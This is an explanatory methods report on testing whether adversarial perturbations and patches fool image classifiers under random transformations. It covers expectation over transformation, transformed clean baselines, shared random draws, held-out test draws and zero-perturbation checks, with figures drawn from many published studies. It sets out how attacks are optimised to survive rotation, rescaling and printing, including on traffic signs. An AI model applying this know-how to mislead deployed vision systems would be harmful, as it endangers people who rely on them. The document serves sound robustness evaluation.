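# Testing whether an adversarial perturbation really fools an image classifier under random transformations

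## What the test has to show and why accuracy alone does not show it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers in this literature are neural networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Researchers score them by accuracy, the share of test images that get the right label.

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image computed to make a classifier err. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, define it as the difference $x' - x$ between an ordinary image $x$ and its altered version $x'$, which they call an adversarial example. Their definition requires that $x'$ still resemble a valid input to a human. Without that condition, anyone could make an adversarial example by painting the picture black.

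Some perturbations spread over the whole image, with a limit on how much the attacker may change each colour value. The limit is commonly 4 or 16 steps on the scale of 255, written as $\epsilon = 4/255$ or $16/255$. Others are confined to a patch, a small area that the attacker may repaint freely. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) describes such patches as printed stickers or posters placed in a scene, and tests digital ones 50, 25 and 10 pixels across. A square patch 50 pixels wide covers about 5% of a square image 224 pixels wide, a common input size for classifiers.

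In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance, such as "rifle" for an image of a turtle, while in an untargeted attack any wrong label will do. The strongest attacks of either kind are what NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the system completely and can compute how each pixel affects the output. Real attackers seldom know that much, but the main reason to study these attacks, according to NIST, is to test a system against the worst case.

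### Optimising over random transformations

An attacker may compute a perturbation for one exact grid of pixels, but the classifier rarely receives that exact grid. The camera may be tilted, a website may rescale and compress the image, or the light may change. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) reported, citing earlier experiments, that perturbations made by the standard methods often stop working after minor changes like these. Researchers at the time disagreed about whether physical attacks were a practical danger.

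The first step is to specify which changes count. A transformation distribution is a set of image operations, with a range for each parameter, from which a program samples at random. For flat images, Athalye and colleagues used rescaling by a factor between 0.9 and 1.4, rotation by up to 22.5 degrees either way, lightening or darkening by up to 0.05 (on a brightness scale from 0 to 1), Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.1, and any shift that keeps the picture in the frame. One draw sets all of these at once, for example a scale of 1.12, a rotation of 8 degrees to the left, a slight darkening, a little noise and a shift of a few pixels.

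An ordinary targeted attack looks for the image $x'$, within the permitted distance of $x$, to which the classifier gives the highest probability of the target label $y_{adv}$. Athalye and colleagues replaced that single probability with an average over the distribution $T$ and called the method expectation over transformation, or EOT. In the form that they actually optimised, the attacker solves

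$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_{adv} \mid t(x'))\big] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big].$$

Here $t$ is one randomly drawn transformation and $t(x')$ is the image that reaches the classifier. The left-hand term favours images that look like the target class to the classifier across the whole range of transformations. The right-hand term penalizes visible change, where $d$ is a colour distance chosen to roughly match human perception and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The program can't compute these averages exactly, so it samples some transformations, applies them to the current image, calculates how each pixel should change to improve the average result, changes the pixels slightly, and repeats with new samples.

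The technique is still used. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) averages the attacker's loss over $K$ sampled transformations at every step so that the perturbation does not come to depend on one particular resize-and-crop routine. The transformations randomly vary the image size, the interpolation method and, slightly, the position of the crop.

The evaluator estimates the same kind of average, but counts labels instead of using a log-probability, which is convenient for optimising. Let $C(t(x'), y)$ equal 1 if the classifier gives the transformed image the label $y$, and 0 otherwise. The average of $C(t(x'), y_{adv})$ over many draws is the target rate, which Athalye and colleagues call adversariality. Replacing $y_{adv}$ with the true label gives accuracy under transformation.

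These draws have to be new, because draws that were used to optimize the perturbation or to choose among candidates will overstate its success rate. For their three-dimensional objects, Athalye and colleagues tried several values of $\lambda$ and kept the example with the smallest value that still held a target rate above 90% on 100 held-out draws. Because those 100 draws were used to choose the example, they can't give an unbiased estimate of its target rate.

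The result applies only to the chosen distribution of transformations. Athalye and colleagues say that EOT gives no guarantee outside that distribution, and some distributions defeat any attack. For example, no perturbation can survive a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value. Athalye and colleagues also say that an image needs a larger perturbation to fool the classifier under rotation, shifting and rescaling than under rotation of up to 30 degrees alone. A tester who asks for more robustness will therefore generally be testing bigger changes to the image.

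### A thousand images, a thousand draws each

Athalye and colleagues' experiment on flat images is still a good template. They took the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, picked a random target class for each, and used EOT to compute one adversarial example per image against InceptionV3, a standard classifier of the time. Then they put each original and each adversarial image through 1,000 random transformations and recorded the labels. For the three-dimensional version, they took ten digital models, such as a barrel, a dog and a sofa, and chose 20 target classes for each. They computed the resulting 200 adversarial surface textures and rendered each from 100 random poses.

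| Images | Accuracy, mean (standard deviation) | Target rate, mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 2D originals | 70.0% (36.4%) | 0.01% (0.3%) |
| 2D adversarial | 0.9% (2.0%) | 96.4% (4.4%) |
| 3D originals | 68.8% (31.2%) | 0.01% (0.1%) |
| 3D adversarial | 1.1% (3.1%) | 83.4% (21.7%) |

The row for the 2D originals shows that the classifier got 30% of them wrong, even though nobody had attacked those images. Part of that is ordinary error, since InceptionV3 scores 78.0% on ImageNet as a whole with no transformations. The 1,000 images are only a fraction of that set, so the 8-point gap in accuracy is at best a rough guide to how much the transformations reduce accuracy.

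The standard deviation of 36.4% also shows that the failures are concentrated in certain images. If every image had the same 70% chance of being classified correctly under a random draw, accuracies measured over 1,000 draws would differ from image to image by only a percentage point or two. The much larger spread means that the classifier gets some images right under nearly every draw and others under hardly any.

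In the 2D test, the perturbation therefore lowered accuracy by about 69 points, from 70.0% to 0.9%, and not by the 99 points that a reader might infer from the adversarial accuracy alone. The target rate shows that the attack works whichever figure is used. The classifier often mislabeled the originals, but almost never as the class the attacker had chosen, whereas it assigned that class to the perturbed images 96.4% of the time. Random distortion alone would not produce the chosen labels so consistently across a thousand images. For the 3D objects, the target rate is lower and much more uneven, with a long tail of textures that worked poorly, but the difference between 83.4% for the perturbed objects and 0.01% for the originals is also conclusive.

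Few tests produce results like this. Often the attack is untargeted, was computed for a different classifier, or only partly survives the transformations, and the evaluator has to explain a modest drop in accuracy.

### Sixteen points and four explanations

The rest of this report uses an invented example in which an evaluator has 500 images and the classifier labels 460 of them (92%) correctly. The evaluator samples transformations once for each image and applies the same draw to the clean copy and to an adversarially perturbed copy. The classifier correctly labels 410 of the transformed clean images (82%) and 380 of the transformed perturbed images (76%).

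It would be careless to compare 76% accuracy with 92% and report a drop of 16 points. It would be worse to report the usual untargeted "attack success rate", the share of perturbed images that get any wrong label. Over all 500 images that would be 24%, including 40 images that the classifier mislabeled even before the attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by testing only on images that every system in the comparison gets right before the attack. That is sensible, but if the check uses untransformed images, it does not exclude errors that the transformations later cause.

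A drop in accuracy like this can come from the transformations, the mere size of the change to the image, chance, or the structure that the attacker computed. Only the last would mean that the perturbation really fools the classifier.

The transformations account for 10 of the 16 points lost in the example, since accuracy falls from 92% to 82% with no perturbation present. Such a loss is not unusual. In *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance*, Kirupakaran (2026) shrank ImageNet images step by step, without any attack, and recorded the smallest relative size at which each of 20 pretrained classifiers kept a set fraction of its full-size accuracy. More accurate classifiers tolerated more shrinking (the correlation between accuracy and smallest size was −0.89). On the fitted line, the smallest size is about 74% of the original for a classifier with 70% accuracy and about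 61% for one with 80% accuracy. Twenty models is a small sample, but the spread is wide enough that an evaluator should not assume the transformations cause the same share of the loss as they did in a test of another classifier.

Recent work still omits accuracy under the random transformation alone. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) combined adversarial patches with natural noise. The accuracy of ResNet-18, a small standard network, fell from 76.08% on clean images to 29.78% with a patch and 3.40% with a patch plus Gaussian noise. They conclude that noise makes patches more effective, but their accuracy table has no column for noise alone, so noise alone could explain the drop from 29.78% to 3.40%. The same problem affects their results for ViT-B/16, a larger and more robust network. The patch lowers its accuracy by less than 3 points, from 85.10% to 82.68%, and adding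 Gaussian noise lowers it to 68.23%. The noise may have made the patch effective, or it may have reduced accuracy by itself.

Kumar and Agarwal also report attack success rates. These are well below the error rates, so they presumably count only images classified as the patch's target class. For ResNet-18, the success rate rises from 46.11% to 78.31% when noise is combined with the patch, which looks like a real interaction. For ViT-B/16, it rises from 0.71% to 4.14%, far too little to explain a loss of 14 points.

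*RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, has a similar gap. It compares attack success on downscaled or cropped adversarial images with the detectors' performance on untransformed clean images. After downscaling to 64 by 64 pixels, attack success rates ranged from 3.2% to 60.9%, but some unknown part of those rates is due to the downscaling itself.

Subtracting the 10 points leaves 6, the perturbation effect. Some of that effect could come from altering the image at all, rather than from computing the alteration to fool the classifier. A sticker over a dog's face, for example, hides the face whatever is printed on it. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes tests that replaced the optimised content of a patch with plain black, uniform noise or an unrelated sign. Patches in the foreground still had some effect, though the optimised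 content always had the largest.

Wang and colleagues raise the same suspicion about perturbations that cover the whole image, arguing that with a cap of 16/255, high untargeted success against a classifier the attacker never saw may reflect plain damage to the picture. Among the attacks they computed on an ordinary ResNet-50, the best average success rate fell from 71.9% to 14.3% when they lowered the cap to 4/255, and to 11.7% when they kept the larger cap but required a specific wrong label. These figures fit their argument but don't prove it, because a weaker perturbation or a harder goal would also lower the success of a genuine attack. A more direct check is to use a control perturbation, a harmless change of the same size or area, such as the blank and random-noise patches in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025).

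The 500 images and the random transformations applied to them are both samples. With 500 other images or another random seed, the 82% and 76% would each shift by a point or two, and the gap of 30 images between them would change too. A significance test is needed to judge whether that gap is larger than chance would produce.

**The computed structure** is the pattern of pixels that the attacker's optimisation found. No single accuracy figure isolates its effect. In the example, it might account for all 6 points or for none.

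The perturbation might account for more than 6 of the failures. The classifier already mislabels 90 of the clean images under the random transformations, and the perturbation cannot add to the error count on those. If it would have fooled the classifier on some of them under gentler transformations, the subtraction attributes those failures to the transformations alone. The same overlap was hidden in the 30% of Athalye and colleagues' original images that the classifier got wrong without an attack, but there the target rate showed that the perturbation had an effect even on images the classifier would have mislabeled anyway.

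## Building the transformed test set

An arm is one version of the test set, such as the clean images or the adversarially perturbed ones. In the invented example, the classifier scored 82% on the clean arm under transformation and 76% on the perturbed arm. This 6-point gap measures the perturbation's effect only if the arms differ in nothing else, and most of the work of building the test set goes into ensuring that.

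### Operations and ranges

The evaluator starts by listing the ways an image could change before it reaches the classifier. A website will probably resize and compress an uploaded photograph, but won't tilt it. A car's camera captures a road sign at an angle, as the light and distance change.

Sometimes the evaluator can put an image through the real process and measure how it changes. *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes printing an image and scanning it back in, which blurred it by about one pixel horizontally and half a pixel vertically. The researchers then added the same blur to their simulation.

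Each operation needs a range, and published ranges differ a lot. *Vision Transformers* (2025) rotates a patch by up to 20 degrees either way and scales its dimensions to between 25% and 125% of the original, so the smallest version covers a sixteenth of the original area. It also shears the patch, multiplies its contrast by 0.8 to 1.2 and adds Gaussian noise. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025), which attacks traffic-light detectors, rotates the patch by at most 10 degrees in the image plane and tilts it by at most 5 degrees, but multiplies its brightness by 0.4 to 1.6.

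The evaluator should write down the units as well as the numbers. *Vision Transformers* gives a brightness "jittering" of ±0.1, which could mean adding up to 0.1 to every pixel or multiplying every pixel by 0.9 to 1.1. For a dark pixel of value 0.1, adding could double it to 0.2, while multiplying would raise it to 0.11 at most.

The effect of a range in relative units also depends on the size of the original image. Halving a photograph 2,000 pixels wide destroys much less of what a classifier needs than halving one 200 pixels wide. *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2021) therefore resized every image to 256 pixels on its shorter side before degrading it. It also named the library function and the interpolation method, so readers don't have to rely on a default that may later change.

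All of this should be settled before anyone looks at results for perturbed images, although the transformed baseline can help rule out ranges that are too harsh.

### Blur before or after shrinking

Applying the same operations in a different order can produce a different image. Suppose part of a picture consists of one-pixel-wide vertical stripes, alternating between black (0) and white (255). One operation is a light horizontal blur, which replaces each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. The other halves the picture's width by keeping every second pixel.

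The order of the transformations can change what the classifier receives. Suppose part of an image consists of alternating black and white stripes, each one pixel wide. Blurring it first turns every pixel to 127.5, so the area is plain grey after the resolution is halved. If we instead halve the resolution first by dropping every other pixel, only the black stripes remain, and the area is still black after the blur.

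Good resizing functions smooth the image before they discard pixels, so the difference is rarely this large. The order of blurring and shrinking still affects the width of the blur, though. A blur with a standard deviation of 2 pixels on an image 896 pixels wide shrinks to half a pixel when the program reduces the image to 224 pixels. The same 2-pixel blur is four times as wide relative to the image if the program applies it after shrinking.

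The evaluator should apply transformations in the order they would occur in the real setting. Blurring and scaling can go in either order, depending on what is being modelled. *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (2023) explains that blurring before scaling corresponds to an object that is itself blurry, while blurring after scaling corresponds to a fixed amount of blur in the scene. The print-and-scan researchers of 2016 applied translation, noise, blur, cropping and resizing, in that order, to match their understanding of image acquisition. For a road sign, a sensible order is perspective, lighting, blur, shrinking to the camera's resolution, noise and then compression.

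*TSS* (2020), a method for proving that a classifier resists given transformations, relies on the fact that Gaussian blur, brightness and contrast changes, and shifts with mirrored edges give the same result in any order. This no longer holds when the program clips values to the permitted range. For example, if a blur averages two neighbouring pixels at 0.95 and 0.05 and a brightening adds 0.1, blurring first gives 0.6. Brightening first raises the lighter pixel to 1.05, which the program clips to 1, so the average is 0.575.

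The number of resizing steps matters too. Shocher (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*, shows that with ordinary software, halving an image's size twice generally gives a different result from reducing it to a quarter in one step. In one experiment, Shocher reduced 50 image crops from 2,047 pixels to 255, either directly or in two to five steps, and the classifier's top predictions changed with the number of steps. The experiment did not measure whether the predictions got worse.

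The arms of an adversarial test can easily end up with different preprocessing by accident. The attacker usually computes the perturbation on an image already reduced to the classifier's input size, while the clean original is still full size. If both then go through the same random rescaling, the perturbed image has been resized one more time than the clean one. The evaluator can avoid this by reducing each image once, saving the result, and making every arm from the saved copy.

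### One set of draws for all arms

Once the operations, ranges and order are fixed, the program samples the draws, stores them, and only then processes any images:

```
operations = [perspective, brightness, blur, resize, noise]   # order is fixed
ranges     = the agreed range for each operation

for each image i:
    for k = 1 to K:
        seed[i,k] = make_seed("final test", name of image i, k)
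        draw[i,k] = sample(ranges, seed[i,k])    # includes the noise pattern
        save seed[i,k] and draw[i,k]

for each arm in [clean, zero, adversarial, control]:
    for each image i:
        x = load(arm, i)                         # same size and format in all arms
        for k = 1 to K:
            z = apply(operations, x, draw[i,k])
            label[arm,i,k] = classify(z)
```

The program samples each image's transformations outside the loop over arms, so every arm gets the same draws. If it sampled inside the loop, the clean copy of an image might be rotated by 3 degrees and the perturbed copy by 20, and part of the difference between the arms would be due to chance. These chance differences even out on average over many images, but they still make the estimate noisier. Sharing the draws removes them and allows a comparison image by image.

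Each seed comes from the image's name and the draw number. If the whole test used one running stream of random numbers, a single unreadable file in one arm would shift every later image in that arm onto the wrong draw. The sampled parameters are also worth saving, because the same seed may produce different numbers in another version of the software. With random noise, two arms receive the same draw only if they share the noise pattern as well as the noise level.

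In tests with a real camera, a screen can keep every patch at exactly the same position, orientation and size. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* does this by displaying the patches in turn.

### Transforming the whole image or only the patch

The pseudocode transforms the whole image, including the perturbation. The classifier receives $t(x')$ in the perturbed arm and $t(x)$ in the clean arm, so the right baseline is the transformed clean image.

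In many patch experiments, however, the program rotates or rescales only the patch $q$ and pastes the result $t(q)$ onto an otherwise unchanged photograph. The right baseline is therefore the original photograph $x$, with no transformation applied.

Using the wrong baseline can badly distort the result. Suppose a classifier gets 92% of untouched images right and 82% of transformed ones. If the evaluator transforms only an adversarial patch, leaves the rest of each image unchanged, and measures 76% accuracy, the perturbation effect is 16 points. Subtracting from the transformed baseline would understate it as 6 points.

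If only the patch moves, one prediction per photograph can serve as the baseline for every placement. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* uses this approach, pasting unrotated patches at 12,544 grid positions per image. However, a crisp, evenly lit patch looks unrealistic on a dim, blurry photograph. REAP, a benchmark described in *AdvScene* (2026), reduces this problem by fitting patches to the geometry and lighting of real driving photographs.

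A test may also combine the two, for example by tilting a patch, pasting it in, and then darkening and compressing the whole picture. The baseline is the clean photograph, darkened and compressed with the same draw but not tilted. *AdvScene* reconstructs real scenes from photographs and tests one fixed patch under many conditions. The background changes along with the patch, so the baseline for each view is the same view without the patch.

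### A worked pipeline for traffic signs

*DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018) presents a whole-image pipeline for attacking traffic sign recognition. Its main classifier sorts 32×32-pixel images into 43 kinds of sign and is 98.5% accurate on a standard test set.

Each draw combines three operations. A random perspective change moves the four corners of the picture, which covers rotation, shearing and tilting. A brightness change adds the same constant to every pixel and clips the result. A random resize imitates signs at different distances. The researchers used these operations both to optimise and to test the perturbations.

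To make an attack, they shrank a picture to 32 by 32 pixels and marked the area of the sign to keep the perturbation out of the background. They optimised the perturbation on batches of randomly transformed copies, with a lower limit on its strength because very faint changes disappear in printing. Then they enlarged it and added it to the full-size picture. The test shrinks that picture again, so it includes any effects of enlarging and shrinking on the perturbation.

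Sitawarin and colleagues started from 22 images of real signs and 7 logos, and assigned each one 20 target signs. They applied 10 randomly drawn transformations to each perturbed image and counted how often the classifier gave the target label. They call this target rate "simulated physical attack success."

| Starting image | Perturbed pictures | Target rate, no transformation | Target rate, 10 draws each |
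|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 440 | 54.34% | 36.65% |
| Logos | 140 | 85.71% | 65.07% |

A logo has no correct label among the traffic signs, so its accuracy can't be measured, and the baseline has to be the target rate of the unperturbed logo. Under 100 random transformations, the classifier gave the original logos changing labels with low confidence. An unperturbed logo gets one label per transformation, which can match at most one of its 20 different targets. Its target rate, averaged over those targets, therefore cannot exceed 5%, which is too low to explain the 65%.

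The published rates may still be somewhat inflated, because the researchers also tuned the attack's settings for high simulated success. For the drive-by tests, they used two printed examples of each kind, chosen for their good simulated results. In frames where a sign was detected, the classifier gave the target label 92.82% of the time for altered traffic signs and 52.50% of the time for logos.

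### Testing beyond the range the attack was built for

The transformations in the test can differ from those used to create the attack, and a mismatch can change the result completely. Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021) measured this effect in *Patch Attack Invariance*. They computed patches against ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, for 15 target classes. In early trials, five of these classes had worked well as targets, five moderately well and five poorly.

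For each class they computed several patches, each with a different range of random in-plane rotations. They tested every patch at angles around the full circle, rotating only the patch and pasting it into 320 randomly chosen images at each angle. Their measure is the target rate averaged over all test angles and then over the classes in a group, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rotation during optimisation | Five best targets | Five middling targets | Five worst targets |
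|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Up to 45° either way | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Up to 90° either way | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Up to 180° either way | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.02 |

The patches that scored 0.08 fooled the classifier almost every time when they were upright, but stopped working as soon as they were rotated. A patch that always worked within 14 degrees of upright and never at any other angle would get the same score, which could be mistaken for a failed attack.

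The range of angles tested can reverse a ranking. In the middling group, patches optimised over the full circle succeeded 40% to 80% of the time at every angle, while patches optimised without rotation succeeded close to 100% of the time when upright. The patches optimised without rotation therefore rank higher if the test includes only upright patches, but much lower if it covers all angles.

Optimising over a wider range of angles helps less when the patch turns away from the camera. When Lennon and colleagues widened the range from zero to 60 degrees either way, average success for the five best targets rose only from 0.34 to 0.52. At about 70 degrees, success fell to zero in almost every case, presumably because the patch looks narrow from the side. Varying the distance during optimisation raised the average from 0.31 to 0.67.

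The five worst targets never exceeded 0.04 in the rotation test at any range. Someone who tries only one target class could therefore blame the transformations for a failure caused by a poor choice of target.

At least two tests are useful, one with the transformation distribution that the attacker used and one with the distribution expected in practice. The first shows whether the attack works under the conditions it was built for, and the second whether it works under the conditions it is likely to meet. Testing each operation separately also helps. Lennon and colleagues found little interaction between turning a patch in its plane and turning it away from the camera, which they could tell only because they had first tested each alone. They did not vary light or colour, so their result does not extend to those.

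### Separate draws for optimising, selecting and testing

Even when the ranges match, the final test needs random draws that were not used to optimise or select the perturbation. Stopping rules are an easily overlooked form of selection. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, attacked ten ImageNet pictures under random rotations of up to 30 degrees, using only the classifier's output probabilities. They ran each attack until it passed a 90% target rate on a random sample of 100 transformations, and reported a mean success rate of 95.7%. They do not say whether they measured that rate on new rotations.

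Reporting the target rate from the same draws used to decide when to stop an attack can overstate its success. Suppose an attack has stopped improving at a true target rate of 85%, and the program stops when the rate on 100 random draws exceeds 90%. Each check has about a 5.5% chance of passing by luck. If the program checks 20 times with new draws each time, the chance that at least one check passes is about 68%. The program then records a rate of 91% or more, which is at least 6 points too high. A new set of draws would, on average, give 85%. If the optimiser had also trained on the draws used for checking, the perturbation could fit those particular rotations, and the recorded rate would be an even poorer guide to other rotations.

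Restarting a failed attack is also a form of selection. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ITPATCH*, simulated spots of fluorescent ink on traffic signs and let their search restart from random settings, with five restarts in the main experiment. Restarts are fair because a real attacker can use them. But the draws used to decide whether to restart cannot also be used to estimate the final rate, because reusing them biases the estimate, and the bias grows with the number of candidates.

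The evaluator can include the purpose in the seed, as the pseudocode does with "final test", and keep those draws out of the attacker's program. This precaution is unnecessary only when the test can cover the whole distribution. For example, five angles and three sizes give 15 possible draws, and the evaluator can run them all.

The test may also need new images, depending on the claim. A perturbation computed for one photograph can be tested only on that photograph, so only the randomly drawn transformations change. A patch meant to work on any image needs photographs that the optimiser has never used. *Fool the Stoplight* therefore optimises its patches on the training portions of its datasets and evaluates them on the test portions.

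### Processing differences and the zero-perturbation check

Even when the clean and perturbed images receive identical random transformations, they can differ in ways unrelated to the attack. The clean image often comes straight from the dataset, while the perturbed one has passed through the attacker's code, a file on disk and perhaps another image library.

Operations with the same name can give different results in different libraries. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) shows a specially made 6 by 6 pixel image that becomes entirely black when Pillow resizes it by the nearest-neighbour method and entirely white when OpenCV does. The difference may be hard to see in ordinary photographs, but it can still affect a classifier's output.

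Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, measured such differences with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features that a neural network extracts from two sets of images and is zero when the sets match. They reduced one set of face photographs from 1,024 to 299 pixels with several functions and compared each result with Pillow's bicubic version. Pillow's bilinear function gave a distance of 0.64. PyTorch's bilinear function, with the settings common at the time, gave 4.36, which is larger than the distance of 2.98 between real faces and artificial ones from a strong image generator.

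Lossy saving was worse, with a distance of about 21 when photographs 256 pixels wide were stored as JPEG files at quality 75, Pillow's default. JPEG is lossy even at quality 100. Rounding to whole numbers between 0 and 255 changed the distance by less than 0.01. These distances are between features, so they don't measure how many labels would change. They suggest checking first for a JPEG file in only one of the arms, then for a different resizing function, and then for rounding.

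However, rounding can affect a perturbation more than a photograph. If a pixel's original value is a whole number, rounding erases any change smaller than half a step.

The program should clip the perturbed image to the range 0 to 1 before transforming it, because clipping only afterward can make an attack look stronger than it is. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.98 and the perturbation adds 0.06. An image file can't hold 1.04, so the program clips the pixel to 1. A random transformation that darkens the image by 0.05 then gives 0.95. If the program clips only at the end, the result is 0.99, which this transformation could not produce from any real image file.

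An extra arm with the perturbation set to zero will catch most faults of this kind. The evaluator sends its images through every step that the perturbed images go through, including the code that adds the perturbation, the saving and reloading, the randomly drawn transformations and the classifier. The predictions should match those of the clean arm for every image and every draw. If only a patch is transformed, the evaluator instead pastes in a fully transparent patch and compares the predictions with those for the untouched photographs.

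Equal accuracy does not show that two arms make the same predictions. Both can score 82% on 500 images and still disagree on 40 of them, with each arm correct on 20 that the other gets wrong. When predictions differ, the evaluator can compare the pixel values after each step to find the first step where they differ. If the pixels still match when they reach the classifier, the classifier is causing the difference, for example because a random component was left on.

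Suppose the zero arm in the invented example scored 79% instead of 82%. A processing fault could then account for half of the 6-point perturbation effect. The evaluator should repair the pipeline and run the test again rather than subtract 3 points, because the same fault may affect perturbed images differently.

A zero perturbation never pushes a pixel out of range, so it does not test the clipping, and it cannot show whether rounding or resizing has damaged a real perturbation. *Certified Interface Aliases* (2026) demonstrates patterns that vanish bit for bit when Pillow or torchvision shrinks an image to half size. With simple averaging, for example, adding 1 to a pixel and subtracting 1 from its neighbour leaves the average of the pair unchanged. The evaluator should therefore also reload the saved adversarial images, confirm that they stay within the permitted change, and check that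 they still differ from the clean ones at the classifier's input.

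## Measuring accuracy on transformed clean images

The transformed baseline is the classifier's accuracy on clean images after they undergo the same randomly drawn transformations as the perturbed images. In the invented example, the baseline is 82%, with one transformation drawn per image. That is enough to estimate overall accuracy, but not to tell whether the classifier would misclassify the same 90 images under other draws.

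### Accuracy by image, class and strength

With several draws per image, the results form a grid. Let $c_{ik}$ equal 1 if the classifier gives clean image $i$ its true label after draw $k$, and 0 otherwise. For $n$ images and $K$ draws,

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_{ik}, \qquad \hat{B} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat{p}_i.$$

Here $\hat{p}_i$ is the accuracy on image $i$ across its random transformations, and $\hat{B}$ is the baseline accuracy on transformed clean images. Applying 20 random transformations to each of 500 images gives 10,000 results, and the evaluator can average any subset of them.

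Averaging one image's row of results shows how fragile that image is. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tried every combination on a grid of rotations and shifts. Most images failed at only a few grid points, but a significant fraction failed at 20% or more.

Measuring accuracy by class requires more images, and drawing more random transformations of each image can't replace them. With 500 images and 1,000 ImageNet classes, at least half the classes have no image, so the evaluator has to group classes, for instance into dogs, vehicles and tools. If the 500 images instead cover 43 kinds of traffic sign, each kind has about 12 images, and one image that is always misclassified lowers that kind's accuracy by about 8 percentage points.

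Even broad groups of images can reveal large differences. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about a picture, on copies of each picture rotated by 30 degrees either way. Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed its answer on 13% of the rotated copies of documents, but on only 7% of those from a benchmark of general scenes.

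To measure accuracy by strength, the program groups the cells by their saved parameters, such as rotation in steps of 5 degrees. *CNS-Bench* (2025) grades changes to an image on a scale from 0 to 2.5. One of its classifiers, a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, scores 81% at strength 0, 80% at strength 1, and 67% at strength 2.5. Its average of 77% does not show that nearly all of the loss occurs in the upper half of the scale.

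How strong a transformation looks to a person is a poor predictor of how much it lowers accuracy. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) applied 49 kinds of transformation to the images in two sets of questions about pictures. On one set, MMBench, their strongest darkening lowered the accuracy of nine vision-language models by 1.6 points on average. The mildest setting of glass blur, which scrambles nearby pixels as frosted glass does, lowered it by 8.1 points, more than the medium and strong settings did.

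Saxena and colleagues used one fixed random seed for each image and strength, and argue that such reversals therefore reflect the models and not the sampling. But fixing the seed only makes the result repeatable. Another seed would scramble the pixels differently and could remove a small reversal, and they count even a one-answer difference as a reversal. Testing several seeds per image would show which reversals are real.

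### What ordinary transformations cost

*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) reports that shifting ImageNet images by one pixel changed the top label for nearly 30% of them in the worst cases. The networks keep only some values as they process an image, for example every second one in each direction, so a one-pixel shift changes which values they keep.

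How often a one-pixel shift changed ResNet-50's label depended heavily on how the image was prepared. When a square was cut from the photograph and resized to 224 pixels, moving the square by one pixel changed the label on 6% of images. When the whole photograph was shrunk to 100 pixels on its shorter side and placed on a black background, moving it by one pixel changed the label on 20%. For another published version of the same network, the figures were 14% and 29%. A baseline may therefore not carry over even between networks with the same name.

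These rates of label change overstate the loss of accuracy, because a changed label may replace one wrong answer with another or correct a mistake.

Saxena and colleagues report the accuracy of recent open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The table shows some of the drops in accuracy, averaged over nine models. MMBench mostly tests visual perception, while MMMU-Pro contains university-style questions that need more reasoning.

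| Transformation | Loss on MMBench (points) | Loss on MMMU-Pro (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic contrast | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Conversion to grey | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Left-right mirroring | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Mild glass blur | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| Inverted colours | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Upside-down mirroring | 10.3 | 4.2 |

The most harmful of the 133 settings lowered each model's MMBench score by between 26 and 34 points. Each of these drops came from a single transformation, whereas a random draw in an adversarial test usually combines several.

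Some published figures on rotation measure how well models compare images rather than how accurately they classify them. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) asked models whether one picture was a rotated copy of another. On handwritten characters, GPT-5.2 recognised 70.19% of the true pairs. A model might fail at this comparison and still name a rotated object correctly, so the figure can't serve as a baseline for classification accuracy.

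### Floors and ceilings

The losses on MMMU-Pro look smaller partly because the pictures add less to accuracy there. When Saxena and colleagues also asked the questions without pictures, average accuracy fell by 46.7 points on MMBench, from about 88% to about 41%, but by only 11.9 points on MMMU-Pro, from about 36% to about 24%. The models therefore answered many of the MMMU-Pro questions from the text alone. A transformation that makes every picture useless would lower accuracy by about four times as many points on MMBench as on MMMU-Pro.

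Dividing each accuracy drop by the drop from removing the picture gives a fairer comparison. Mild glass blur removes about 17% of what the picture contributes on MMBench (8.1 of 46.7 points) and about 46% on MMMU-Pro (5.5 of 11.9).

*UMM-JEPA* (2026) measures how much a model relies on the picture by replacing it with one from a different question, resized to the same dimensions. In a separate test, half of each picture was blanked out with the same random mask for two models, and one lost 7.3 points while the other lost 2.3. The paper warns that the model with the larger loss may be less robust or may just rely more on the picture. Likewise, a vision-language model whose accuracy on clean images stays steady when they are transformed may be ignoring the images, in which case no perturbation of them can have much effect.

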